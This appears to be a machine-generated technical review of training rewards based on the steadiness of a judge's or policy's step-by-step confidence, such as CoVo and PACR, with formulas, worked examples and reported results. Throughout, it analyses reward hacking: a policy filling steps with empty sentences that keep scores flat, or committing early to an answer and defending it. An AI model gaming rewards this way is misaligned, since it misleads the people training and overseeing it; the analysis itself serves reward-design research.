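# Rewarding a judge's steady confidence, and how a policy can game it

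## A judge's confidence, step by step, and how its steadiness is measured

Large language models solve hard problems by writing out steps. A second program, the judge, can estimate after each step how likely the work is to be right. Several research groups have found that this estimate changes differently in correct and incorrect solutions, and some have rewarded models for solutions in which it stays steady or rises evenly. A *smoothness reward* is one that increases when the estimate changes less, or more evenly. A model trained with such a reward may learn to write text that keeps the estimate steady instead of learning to reason well.

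The model under training is the *policy*. One attempt by the policy, from its first line to its final answer, is a *trajectory*, and whatever scores the trajectory is the *judge*. If the judge gives a score after every step, the scores in order form a *confidence trajectory*. Some researchers start a new step at every line break or full stop, others only at blank lines, so the same solution can yield six scores or twenty. The policy also affects the number of scores, because it writes the line breaks.

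### Where the number comes from

A *process reward model* is a language model trained to score every step of a solution, not only the final answer. The one in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) predicts, at the end of each step, whether that step is correct. Others, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out, predict the chance that the solution, continued from this point, will end in the right answer. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues built a model of this second kind. Its training data come from continuing each partial solution 16 times and counting how many continuations reach the right answer. The trained model's score for a step is the probability it gives to the word "Yes", divided by the total probability it gives to "Yes" and "No".

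Judges also differ in how they score the steps after an error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a partial solution as wrong from its first error onward, so an accurate judge gives a low score at the error and never raises it, whatever the policy writes next. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues against this convention because later reasoning can correct an earlier error. At each step, its model estimates the probability that the step breaks a valid derivation and the probability that it repairs a broken one. If the score is 0.3 and the next step carries no risk of a new error, a repair probability of 0.57 raises the score to 0.7.

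A general-purpose language model can serve as a judge without special training if the user shows it the problem and the work and asks for a YES or a NO. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) measure the judge's confidence as the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. A judge at 0.51 and a judge at 0.99 both answer YES, but this fraction shows the difference in their confidence. Gulati and Wunder score finished solutions, but asking the same question after each step gives a confidence trajectory.

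This reading assumes that the judge opens its reply with the verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested judges that pick the better of two responses. Three judges from the Qwen3 family of open models opened with something else on 12% to 49% of pairs. When the researchers forced a reading on those pairs, swapping the order of the two responses flipped it 89.7% of the time, so it mostly reflected which response came first.

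A third kind of confidence number comes from the policy's own probabilities, without a separate judge. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, cut a solution off after each step, add a line asking for an answer based on the reasoning so far, and record the probability the model gives at that point to its eventual answer. This is easy with multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. For free-form answers, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, average the log-probability over the words and word pieces of the answer, so that a long answer does not look unlikely just because of its length.

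Both of these groups of methods track the policy's own final answer, whether it is right or wrong. *PACR* (2025) instead tracks the known correct answer and rewards a rise in its probability. This makes the reward *anchored*, meaning that it depends at some point on a checked result, and growing more confident in a wrong answer does not raise it.

Steady confidence may also mean that the reasoning had no effect on the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found mostly flat confidence trajectories in ordinary instruction-tuned models on most of their tasks. They read this as a sign, though not proof, that the models settled on an answer first and then justified it.

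### Level and movement

The height of the scores, their *level*, is one property of a confidence trajectory, and the amount they move is another. For scores $c_1$ to $c_T$ the usual summaries are:

- The mean, $\bar c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$, which measures level.
- The variance, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c_t-\bar c)^2$, the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation.
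- The total variation, $\sum_{t=2}^{T}\lvert c_t-c_{t-1}\rvert$, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, upward or downward.
- The sum of squared changes, $\sum_{t=2}^{T}(c_t-c_{t-1})^2$, which charges more for one big jump than for several small moves of the same total size.
- The second difference, $c_{t+1}-2c_t+c_{t-1}$, which is the change in the change. It is zero wherever the scores run in a straight line. Squaring the second differences and adding them gives one number for the whole trajectory.

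Suppose twelve boxes hold eight pens each, fifteen pens are faulty, and the problem asks how many work. On one attempt, the policy sets up the multiplication (the judge's score is 0.6), writes that 12 × 8 is 86 (0.3), corrects this to 96 (0.7), and subtracts 15 to get 81 (0.9). On another, it writes four reasonable-sounding sentences about counting carefully and keeping the faulty pens apart but computes nothing, and the judge gives each sentence 0.55. These scores are hypothetical, as is the attempt with evenly rising scores in the last row of the table.

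| Attempt | Scores | Mean | Variance | Total variation | Squared changes | Squared second differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 0.6, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.047 | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Flat | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even climb | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0 |

The repaired attempt reaches the right answer, but the judge's confidence in it has a standard deviation of 0.217. The flat attempt scores perfectly on every measure of movement without giving an answer, and its mean confidence is only 0.075 lower. A reward equal to the mean minus λ times the variance therefore ranks the flat attempt first once λ exceeds 1.6.

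People sometimes call a reward of this kind "second-order", which can refer either to the variance, a second moment, or to curvature, which the second difference measures. The two can rank the same attempts in opposite ways. The even climb has a slightly larger variance than the repaired attempt, so a penalty on variance is higher for the even climb, as if it were less steady, but a penalty on curvature is zero for it. Variance also ignores order, so shuffling the repaired attempt's four scores leaves the variance at 0.047 but changes the total variation and the second differences. No measure of movement in the table distinguishes a climb from a decline. Scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 give the same figures as the even climb in every column, although the judge's confidence is falling.

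The level also depends on how researchers combine the step scores into one number. Li and colleagues compare solutions by the average step score. *Let's Verify Step by Step* multiplies the scores together. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, use the last score for one process reward model and the lowest score for another, according to what each model's developers trained it to predict. The repaired attempt scores higher than the flat one on the average, on the last score (0.9 against 0.55) and narrowly on the product (0.113 against 0.092), but it scores lower on the minimum (0.3 against 0.55). A reward based on the minimum therefore already penalizes a visible mistake that is later repaired, even without a smoothness term.

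The choice of judge also changes the figures. A judge whose confidence never recovers after a first error might score the repaired attempt 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3. The variance then drops from 0.047 to 0.017 and the mean from 0.625 to 0.375, so the attempt looks steadier and worse, although its text and correct answer are unchanged.

Li and colleagues rank solutions by the average of μ − λσ, where μ is the score at a step and σ is the process reward model's estimate of its own uncertainty about that score. This resembles a smoothness score, but σ doesn't measure how much scores vary across steps. An attempt with the same score at all four steps has zero variance across them, even though σ can be large at every step.

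### Learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an attempt, a program computes a reward for it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make text with a higher reward more probable. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) formalizes this by treating the prompt and the text so far as the state, and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. Training seeks the parameters with the highest expected sum of rewards. An *outcome reward* comes from checking the final result against the truth, for instance by comparing a number with an answer key. It is hard to fake, but it arrives only once per attempt and doesn't show which steps were good. A judge that scores every step supplies that information, which is much of its appeal.

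*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm in which the policy makes many attempts at the same question, 64 in that paper. The algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage sets how strongly training pushes the tokens of that attempt up or down. If one attempt in four is right, outcome rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 become an advantage of 1.73 for the correct attempt and −0.58 for each of the others. In the version for process reward models, the algorithm normalises all the step scores in the group and credits each token with the scores of its own step and every later one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that an attempt's advantage depends only on how it compares with the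 others in its group. If all four attempts fail, every outcome advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question, which Gan and colleagues give as a reason to bring in step scores. But dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If the judge's rewards are 0.52, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.49, the top attempt gets an advantage of 1.63, nearly as much as the single correct attempt in the earlier example.

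*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues give a simple example in which the reward goes to the most common answer among a model's attempts, so the policy can collect it by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Step scores can be gamed too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that if a process reward model favours plausible-looking steps over valid ones, the policy may learn to sound right more often than it is right. Tiwari and colleagues observed a similar gap in GRPO training, where the judge's reward rose above 0.8 but accuracy never exceeded about 4%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a well-known reasoning model, lists reward hacking among the limits of pure reinforcement learning, and the model's developers relied on rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks.

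### Diagnosing, selecting and training

How much this matters depends on how people use the score. In diagnosis, they use it only to estimate whether a finished answer is correct, without changing the policy or its text. *STEP* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) averages the probability of the final answer over the steps, and one version gives later steps more weight. This average measures how high the confidence is, while *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) comes closer to measuring how it changes. In that study, answers were more often correct when the model's uncertainty fell at every step, but the total size of the fall barely predicted correctness. Diagnosis needs only a correlation between the score and correctness, provided that new solutions resemble earlier ones. Gulati and Wunder, who use their score to decide which answers a person should review, state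 that they do not consider an adversary who manipulates the solutions.

*TrajSelector* (2025) describes a system that scores each step of several finished attempts between 0 and 1, pools the scores for each attempt, and picks the attempt with the highest pooled score as the best. This tends to favor attempts the judge overrates as well as good ones. But selection doesn't change the policy, so among 16 attempts, an empty one with perfectly flat scores can win only if the policy happened to write it.

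Training removes that limit. Each update makes high-scoring text more common, including text that scores high for a bad reason, and the next attempts come from the updated policy. A flat attempt that turned up once in a thousand tries can become the policy's usual output. A correlation that holds among solutions from an untrained policy is therefore weak evidence about what the policy will write after training on the score. CoVo, the method of Zhang and colleagues, trains a policy this way by rewarding the steadiness of its own answer probabilities.

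A policy trained with a smoothness reward might learn to reason better, or it might learn to keep the judge's scores steady. Experiments address much of this question. Researchers have measured how steady confidence relates to correctness, trained policies on their own confidence, and observed policies exploiting separate judges' scores. We can derive from the formulas which trajectories a smoothness reward favors and how far it trades higher scores for steadier ones. Nobody appears to have published a training run that rewards low variance in a separate judge's step scores, so it is still a prediction that the flat attempt would win in that setup.

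## The evidence that steady confidence goes with correct answers

Zhang and colleagues, who developed CoVo, report one of the largest differences in how a model's confidence develops during correct and incorrect attempts. They sampled several attempts at each problem, collected the different final answers, and worked out after every step which of those answers the model rated most likely. An attempt's *volatility* is the last point at which the model favoured an answer other than the one the attempt ended with, as a fraction of the attempt's length. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, that point came on average about a quarter of the way through correct attempts (a volatility of 0.271) and about four-fifths of the way through incorrect ones (0.821).

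The gap was nearly as wide outside mathematics. Volatility averaged 0.310 for correct attempts and 0.822 for incorrect ones on MMLU, which covers school and university subjects; 0.386 and 0.867 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; and 0.227 and 0.761 on CommonsenseQA. Volatility also varied more among correct attempts (a spread of 0.238 on MATH-500, against 0.117 for incorrect ones), so some right answers settled late. The spread printed for incorrect GPQA attempts, 0.785, is impossible for a measure that stays between 0 and 1 and is probably a misprint.

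### Settling early

Despite its name, volatility measures how late a rival answer overtakes the model's answer, not how much the model's confidence moves. Confidence in the answer can swing between 0.5 and 0.95 throughout, and volatility is still zero if no rival overtakes it.

Part of the gap may also reflect which answer the model favored before it wrote anything. If it favored the right answer, every attempt that ends there looks settled early, while an attempt that ends elsewhere has to shift away from that answer first. If it favored a wrong answer, the attempts that end in that wrong answer look settled. Zhang and colleagues also concentrate on problems where the attempts disagree, which leaves out problems where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

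Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also found that early settling goes with correctness. They tracked *entropy*, which is zero when one option has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads across more options. After each reasoning step, they asked the model for an answer and averaged the entropy of its probabilities over the words of that answer. They tested three open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on 100 problems in coding, mathematics, science and logic. Entropy stayed high for a while, dropped abruptly and then stayed low. In the 4-billion-parameter model, fewer than 20% of the answers were right before the drop and more than 60% after it.

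On easy problems the drop came 30% to 34% of the way through the attempt, and on hard ones 52% to 56%. Earlier drops went with correct final answers, but the correlation was weaker in the strongest model (−0.26) than in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the output of a larger one (−0.45). Difficulty could explain some of this correlation, because hard problems both delay the drop and cause more errors. The averaged curve may also make the drop look sharper than it usually is, because Xu and colleagues aligned the attempts at their steepest fall before averaging, though they also show the drop in individual attempts.

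If sound reasoning often contains one sudden jump in confidence, a reward for small changes penalizes that reasoning. When confidence rises from 0.2 to 0.9 in a single step, the sum of squared changes is 0.49, but when it rises in seven equal steps, the sum is 0.07. CoVo's volatility doesn't have this problem because it ignores the size of the jump.

### Never becoming less sure

A model can settle on an answer late in an attempt and still become steadily more certain throughout. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* describes a way to test for this steady increase. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, worked through each problem once. It then wrote five continuations from the end of each step, and the entropy of the five resulting answers measured its uncertainty at that point. An attempt counts as *monotone* if this entropy never rises by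 more than 0.01 from one step to the next.

On the full test set of GSM8K, which consists of 1,319 grade-school word problems, 68% of attempts were monotone. Of these, 93.2% were correct, against 81.7% of the rest. On MATH-500 only 27% were monotone, but the gap was larger: 63.7% against 30.4%. Accuracy also fell with every additional rise in uncertainty:

| Rises in uncertainty | GSM8K attempts | Correct | MATH-500 attempts | Correct |
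|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 898 | 93.2% | 135 | 63.7% |
| 1 | 302 | 86.4% | 173 | 43.4% |
| 2 | 83 | 72.3% | 120 | 24.2% |
| 3 or more | 36 | 63.9% | 72 | 9.7% |

Longer attempts have more chances to fail the monotonicity test. In a pilot on 300 GSM8K problems, 81% of attempts with three steps or fewer were monotone, compared with 65% of those with six or more. But length doesn't explain the whole effect, because monotonicity and correctness still had a correlation of 0.18 in the pilot when length was held constant. Monotonicity also predicted correctness when difficulty was controlled for, using the agreement among three separately sampled attempts as a rough measure.

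The size of the gap is less certain. It was 21.9 percentage points in the pilot, but 5.2, 8.3 and 13.8 in three repeats with different random seeds. With a different model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, it was 34.7 points.

For reward design, the more important result is that the size of the largest rise in entropy was no more informative than the total fall. Among the pilot attempts that failed the test, the correlation between the largest rise's size and correctness was −0.017. How often the model became less sure mattered, but how much less sure it became did not. The variance, the total variation and the squared changes all depend on the size of the changes, so a reward that penalizes any of them penalizes something that had almost no predictive value in this experiment.

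The test also misclassified many attempts. In the pilot, 69 of the 221 monotone attempts were wrong, and 37 of the 79 others were right. Because the rule forbids only rises in uncertainty, an attempt passes if its uncertainty never changes. A model that was certain of a wrong answer from its first step would pass. The empty sentences about counting pens carefully would also pass, apart from sampling noise, if they left the model exactly as unsure as before.

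### Spikes, or simply more uncertainty

Confidence can also be tracked at every token, which gives hundreds of readings per attempt instead of a handful. *EDIS* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracks it through the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities and counts two patterns. In a *burst spike*, entropy rises by more than a set amount within a short window. In a *peak-valley spike*, entropy is more than a set amount above its lowest value so far, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as false confidence followed by renewed doubt. Their Entropy Dynamics Instability Score averages the two counts and multiplies that average by one plus the variance of the entropy.

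EDIS was tested on 26,356 answers to mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics. The usual measure for such a test is the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a worse score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scoring would give 0.5. EDIS reached 0.804, and mean entropy, which measures the level of uncertainty, reached 0.673. Among the 10% of answers with the best EDIS scores, 91.1% were correct, compared with 61.0% of the 10% with the lowest mean entropy.

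The score is also useful for selecting among attempts. When Zhu and colleagues generated 128 attempts per problem and kept the eight steadiest, average accuracy rose from 29.9% to 54.5% for the same small model and from 40.9% to 61.9% for its 7-billion-parameter version. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which started at 58.8%, the gain was only 3.4 points.

This is the strongest evidence that a model's token-by-token confidence contains information that its average lacks. But it is less clear that the information comes from the rises and falls in confidence. Language models are almost certain about many tokens, such as the end of a long word, so the lowest entropy so far soon falls close to zero. After that, every token with entropy above the threshold counts as a peak-valley spike, whether or not anything changed just before it, so that half of the score is close to a count of uncertain tokens. The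 score also isn't divided by length, so longer answers have more spikes.

A second token-level study, *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It scored each token by combining the entropy at that token with how far the model's next-token probabilities had moved since the previous token, then rated each attempt by its highest score. Across six Llama and Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the AUC was between 0.64 and 0.71 on GSM8K and between 0.57 and 0.68 on HotpotQA, a set of 7,405 questions that require facts from several documents.

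Chen and colleagues then took the score apart, using 300 GSM8K problems and the smallest Llama model:

| What the rating uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| Both parts together | 0.657 |
| Highest entropy | 0.650 |
| Largest change in entropy between tokens | 0.563 |
| Largest change in the next-token probabilities | 0.511 |

Nearly all of the predictive power came from the model's peak uncertainty. The changes alone did little better than chance. Chen and colleagues suspect that their measure of change was too coarse, because they recorded only the 50 most likely tokens at each position. Still, their result and the construction of EDIS suggest that some of what researchers call instability is high uncertainty at particular moments. A reward for low variance would only partly capture this, since variance is also low when uncertainty is moderate throughout an attempt.

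Right and wrong attempts overlap considerably in both studies. Using a simpler definition of a spike, Zhu and colleagues counted an average of 49 spikes in correct solutions and 82 in incorrect ones, with standard deviations of 23 and 39. If both counts followed bell curves, a randomly chosen correct solution would have more spikes than a randomly chosen incorrect one about a quarter of the time.

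### When the unsteady attempt is the right one

Some instability comes from a model finding and fixing its own mistake. Chen and colleagues call this corrective instability, and they tried to separate it from the destructive kind by looking at when instability peaked in each attempt. In 100 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 46% of those with a peak in the first quarter were correct, compared with 14% (2 of 14) of those with a peak in the second half.

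Late trouble could be worse simply because it leaves less time to recover. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only the first 50 tokens of each attempt, and attempts with early peaks were still right more often (54%) than those with late peaks (28%). In a larger set of 900 attempts, the most likely token's lead over the runner-up also shrank more sharply at the peak when the final answer was right. They take this as a sign of a decisive revision.

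Because variance ignores order, a penalty on it can't tell an early dip from a late one.

On one task the relationship reversed. ReClor is a set of multiple-choice questions about logical arguments, and on 300 of them the small Llama model's instability had an AUC of 0.054, meaning that its right answers were almost always less stable than its wrong ones. Only eight answers (2.7%) were right, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to the short-answer format they used. Eight is too few to conclude much about logical reasoning in general, but in this case, where most errors were confident, a reward for stability would have favored the errors.

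Work on *agents*, models that take many actions such as searching the web and running code, shows more clearly how much the signal depends on the task. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) computed 48 features from the probabilities an agent gave to its own tokens. The features describe how confidence changes between steps, how it varies within a step, its value at the first and last steps, and the length and structure of the attempt. They then fitted a simple statistical model to these features to predict the agent's success on eight benchmarks, with 165 to 500 tasks each.

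The combined features predicted correct answers better than the agent's confidence at its last step. The AUC rose from 0.699 to 0.752 on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and from 0.614 to 0.706 on GPQA. The gain was smallest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where the AUC rose from 0.604 to 0.644.

The most useful single feature was most often one that describes the first or last step. The model selected features describing change between steps most often overall, so they added information, but usually as a supplement. On GPQA, most of the weight fell on the first and last steps. A predictor fitted on SimpleQA worked as well on HotpotQA as one fitted there (0.732 against 0.729), but on GPQA it scored only 0.629, against 0.706 for one fitted on that task. A fixed formula would have to assume that steadiness means the same thing on every task, which doesn't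 seem to be true.

The signal may not mean the same thing in every model either, since Zhu and colleagues report that their thresholds must be reset for each new one. It doesn't consistently weaken as models get bigger. The correlation Xu and colleagues found was weakest in their strongest model, but in the study by Chen and colleagues the AUC on HotpotQA rose with size in both model families. Apart from the work on agents, which included GPT-4.1 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, these studies used small open models.

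### Whose confidence, and under what conditions

All six studies measure the confidence of the model that wrote the attempt, not that of a separate judge. CoVo, the monotonicity test and the work of Xu and colleagues use the model's uncertainty about its final answer, while EDIS, the instability score and the agent features use its probabilities for the tokens it wrote. Zhang, Xiong and Wu used a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only to mark the agents' final answers as right or wrong.

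This matters because a model's uncertainty while writing can differ from a reader's verdict on the text. In a small example from the monotonicity study, the model also rated its confidence in its finished answers to the 300 pilot problems and, in a separate test, judged whether each answer was right. Keeping the top 74% of answers by confidence rating gave 62.4% accuracy, and keeping the top 74% by the correctness test gave 63.3%. Both are about the same as keeping 74% at random (62.9%), while keeping the monotone attempts gave 68.8%. These were single verdicts by the same model, so they aren't direct evidence of how a separate process reward model's scores would move. But they show that evidence about one kind of confidence can't simply replace evidence about another.

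The other limit, which applies whichever model supplies the confidence, is that the policies that wrote these attempts gained nothing by looking steady. A policy that does gain from looking steady can do so easily, for instance by stating an answer in its first line and defending it from then on. Every later step would probably favor that answer, and volatility would be close to zero whether the answer was right or wrong. The monotonicity study lists models trained to produce monotone trajectories "regardless of correctness" among its directions for future work.

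Zhu and colleagues came closest to testing this link under training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO for 500 steps, and incorrect answers had 1.9 to 2.7 times as many spikes as correct ones throughout. In one version, they used EDIS to give more weight to steady correct attempts and unsteady incorrect ones. The best majority-vote accuracy on 40 competition problems was 66.8%, compared with 59.1% for ordinary GRPO, although 3.0 points of that gain came from selecting steady answers at test time.

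In that run, correctness still determined whether training made an attempt more or less likely, and EDIS changed only by how much. Training still made steady wrong attempts less likely, but by less than unsteady wrong ones. The correlation therefore held in a setting where a policy couldn't get a wrong answer rewarded by showing steady confidence. CoVo removes that protection by making steadiness itself part of the reward, without checking the answer.

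## Training methods that reward steady or rising confidence

CoVo, short for consistency and volatility, rewards a policy according to how early and how persistently it favors its final answer. Zhang and colleagues presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. Other methods reward rising confidence in the true answer, and at least one penalizes variance in a separate judge's scores.

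### How CoVo computes its reward

For each training problem the policy writes 16 attempts, whose different final answers are the candidates. Each attempt has a series of prefixes, starting with the question alone and adding one step at a time. For every prefix $s$ and every candidate answer $y$, a program computes a distance:

$$d(s,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_j \mid s,\, y_{<j})$$

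Here $\pi$ is the policy's probability for the next token and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The distance is small when the policy assigns the answer a high probability given the text up to that point. The calculation is fast because the policy only reads existing text. In Zhang and colleagues' timing test, a 7-billion-parameter model read 3,548 tokens per second but wrote 87.

Two numbers then describe an attempt with $T$ prefixes, numbered from 0 to $T-1$, whose own final answer is $a$:

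- Consistency, $\text{Con}$, is the share of prefixes that are nearer to $a$ than to any other candidate.
- Volatility, $\text{Vol}$, is the measure described earlier: the number of the last prefix that favors another candidate, divided by $T$.

Suppose two attempts have ten prefixes each. The first favors a rival answer on prefixes 0 and 1 and its own answer from then on, so its consistency is 0.8 and its volatility is 0.1. The second favors a rival only on prefixes 0 and 9. Its consistency is also 0.8, but its volatility is 0.9 because the last prefix favors a rival.

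Every prefix after the last disagreement agrees with the final answer, so consistency is at least $1 - \text{Vol} - 1/T$. An attempt with low volatility must therefore have high consistency, but the second attempt shows that the reverse doesn't hold. Consistency separates right from wrong answers about as well as volatility does. It averaged 0.818 for correct attempts and 0.236 for incorrect ones on MMLU, and 0.889 and 0.274 on CommonsenseQA.

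All attempts at a problem share the same first prefix, which is the question without any reasoning. CoVo gives a small advantage to attempts that end in the answer the policy prefers at that prefix, because only those attempts agree with it.

Next, the program groups the attempts by final answer. The simpler of CoVo's two reward formulas, the linear reward, averages consistency minus volatility over the $G$ attempts in a group:

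$$r^{L} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\text{Con}_i - \text{Vol}_i\right)$$

Every attempt in the group receives this same reward, so an attempt that wavers throughout earns as much as the steadiest attempt with the same answer. Training therefore favors answers that tend to come with steady reasoning more than it favors individual steady attempts. Because the formula takes an average, a rare answer can also outscore a common one.

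Zhang and colleagues worried that a few extreme attempts could distort the average, and they preferred a second formula, the vector reward. It treats each attempt as an arrow whose length is the consistency and whose angle, in radians, is the volatility. The reward is the length of the sum of the group's arrows, divided by $G$:

$$r^{V} = \frac{1}{G}\left\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{G}\text{Con}_i\,\big(\cos \text{Vol}_i,\ \sin \text{Vol}_i\big)\right\rVert$$

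Finally, CoVo adds a curiosity bonus to keep the attempts varied, since the method has nothing to compare once they all give the same answer. The bonus is higher when the policy assigned a low probability to its own next step, and it is reduced when the next-token probabilities are far from uniform. The printed pseudocode omits the formula's minus sign on the log-probabilities, which would reward predictable text.

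### What the vector reward measures

Squaring the vector reward and multiplying out gives a sum over all pairs of attempts in the group:

$$\left(r^{V}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\text{Con}_i\,\text{Con}_j\cos(\text{Vol}_i-\text{Vol}_j)$$

Volatility enters only through differences between attempts. If every attempt in a group becomes more volatile by the same amount, all the arrows turn together and their sum keeps its length. Two attempts that each have a consistency of 0.8 show how far this departs from the linear reward:

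| Volatilities | Linear reward | Vector reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | −0.10 | 0.80 |

Two attempts that both waver until the end earn the full 0.80, the same as two that settle almost at once. If one wavers until the end and the other settles early, the reward drops to 0.74. When only one attempt reaches an answer, its reward equals its consistency, regardless of its volatility.

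This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' claim that the vector reward, like the linear one, falls as volatility rises. Their proof, in an appendix, starts from the same pairwise expression but assumes that the attempt whose volatility changes ends up above the rest of its group. For an attempt below the rest, the sign reverses. In the table, raising one volatility from 0.1 to 0.5 while the other stays at 0.9 increases the vector reward from 0.74 to 0.78.

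Volatility also has little effect. It lies between 0 and 1, so no two arrows are more than one radian (about 57 degrees) apart. The arrows cancel most when half the group's total consistency is in arrows at one extreme angle and half is in arrows at the other. Even then, their sum is $\cos(0.5)$, or 87.8%, as long as it would be if they all pointed the same way. The vector reward is therefore always between 87.8% and 100% of the group's mean consistency.

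This reward favors early settling, but almost entirely because many prefixes of an attempt that settles early agree with its answer. The appendix's other argument, about outliers, is correct. If one attempt's consistency is too high, the vector reward rises by no more than the linear reward would.

### What CoVo achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained three open models on mathematics problems, without using the answers, in a single pass over the data. They compared CoVo with methods that do use the answers, including GRPO and Reinforce++, the algorithm that CoVo itself builds on. They also compared it with TTRL, a method that rewards whichever answer is most common among the attempts. The figures are percentages correct on MATH-500:

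| Model | Before training | GRPO, true answers | Reinforce++, true answers | TTRL, majority answer | CoVo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 47.0 | 51.8 | 51.6 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.6 | 67.4 | 67.6 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.4 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 78.4 |

On 500 problems, the lead of 68.2% over 67.4% amounts to four more correct answers, which is well within chance. The four trained versions of each model are practically tied. Gaining this much without an answer key is still notable, but majority voting achieved nearly the same gain without using the steps, so final accuracy in these runs is weak evidence that the shape of the confidence trajectory matters. Zhang and colleagues also argue that CoVo resists reward hacking better than majority voting does, which is a separate question from accuracy after one pass.

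They then trained models with parts of the reward removed. For Qwen2.5-3B the results were:

| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.6 | 85.9 | 29.7 |
| Vector reward and curiosity | 68.2 | 88.7 | 31.7 |
| Vector reward only | 68.0 | 88.4 | 31.3 |
| Linear reward and curiosity | 67.8 | 88.9 | 31.1 |
| Linear reward only | 66.4 | 87.9 | 30.6 |
| Curiosity only | 61.8 | 80.6 | 23.4 |

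Training with the curiosity bonus alone made the model worse. Adding it to the vector reward helped Qwen a little, but the Llama model did slightly better on MATH-500 without it (51.6% against 51.2%). The bonus may matter more for variety than for accuracy. On MATH, Qwen2.5-3B's attempts overlapped less in wording after CoVo than after GRPO, with Self-BLEU scores of 0.789 and 0.920 (1 means complete overlap).

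The ablation has no run with consistency alone, so it doesn't directly test whether volatility contributes anything. The existing runs give little evidence that it does. The linear reward, which weights volatility as much as consistency, did worse on MATH-500 than the vector reward, in which volatility hardly counts. The differences are small enough to be noise, but if anything they suggest that any benefit came from agreement with the final answer.

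The paper also proves a bound on how long CoVo takes to improve real accuracy. The proof assumes that the reward ranks a truly good answer highest, that it rarely mis-scores wrong attempts, and that wrong answers with above-average rewards are rare at the start of training. Because the proof assumes that steadiness and correctness are linked, it cannot show that the link survives training.

### Rewarding rises in confidence in the true answer

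*PACR*, as mentioned earlier, rewards rises in the policy's probability for the known correct answer. The gain from step $k$ is

$$C_k = \log p(\text{true answer} \mid \text{steps } 1 \ldots k) - \log p(\text{true answer} \mid \text{steps } 1 \ldots k-1)$$

PACR has two versions, both of which add a signal to the ordinary outcome reward. Sparse-PACR gives the whole attempt a bonus equal to the share of its steps with a positive gain. Dense-PACR gives each step credit equal to the sum of the gains from that step onward, with later gains discounted. It then rescales the credit at each step across the eight attempts at a problem, so that the attempt with the most credit gets 1 and the one with the least gets 0.

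The sparse version counts a rise of 0.01 as much as a rise of 5, so a long, even climb scores higher than a sudden insight surrounded by steps that change nothing. The dense version rewards the insight. In one attempt the paper describes, a single step that introduced Vieta's formulas (which relate an equation's coefficients to its roots) raised the log-probability of the right answer by 4.83. When asked which of two steps mattered more to a solution, GPT-5 picked the one with the larger gain at a rate well above chance.

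Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use a related signal to make models write less. Their method, SWAP, also tracks the log-probability of the true answer, averaged over the answer's tokens. If $\ell_k$ is this average after step $k$, and $\ell_0$ is its value before any reasoning, the progress reward for the step is

$$\Delta_k = \max\left(0,\ \ell_k - \max_{j<k}\ell_j\right)$$

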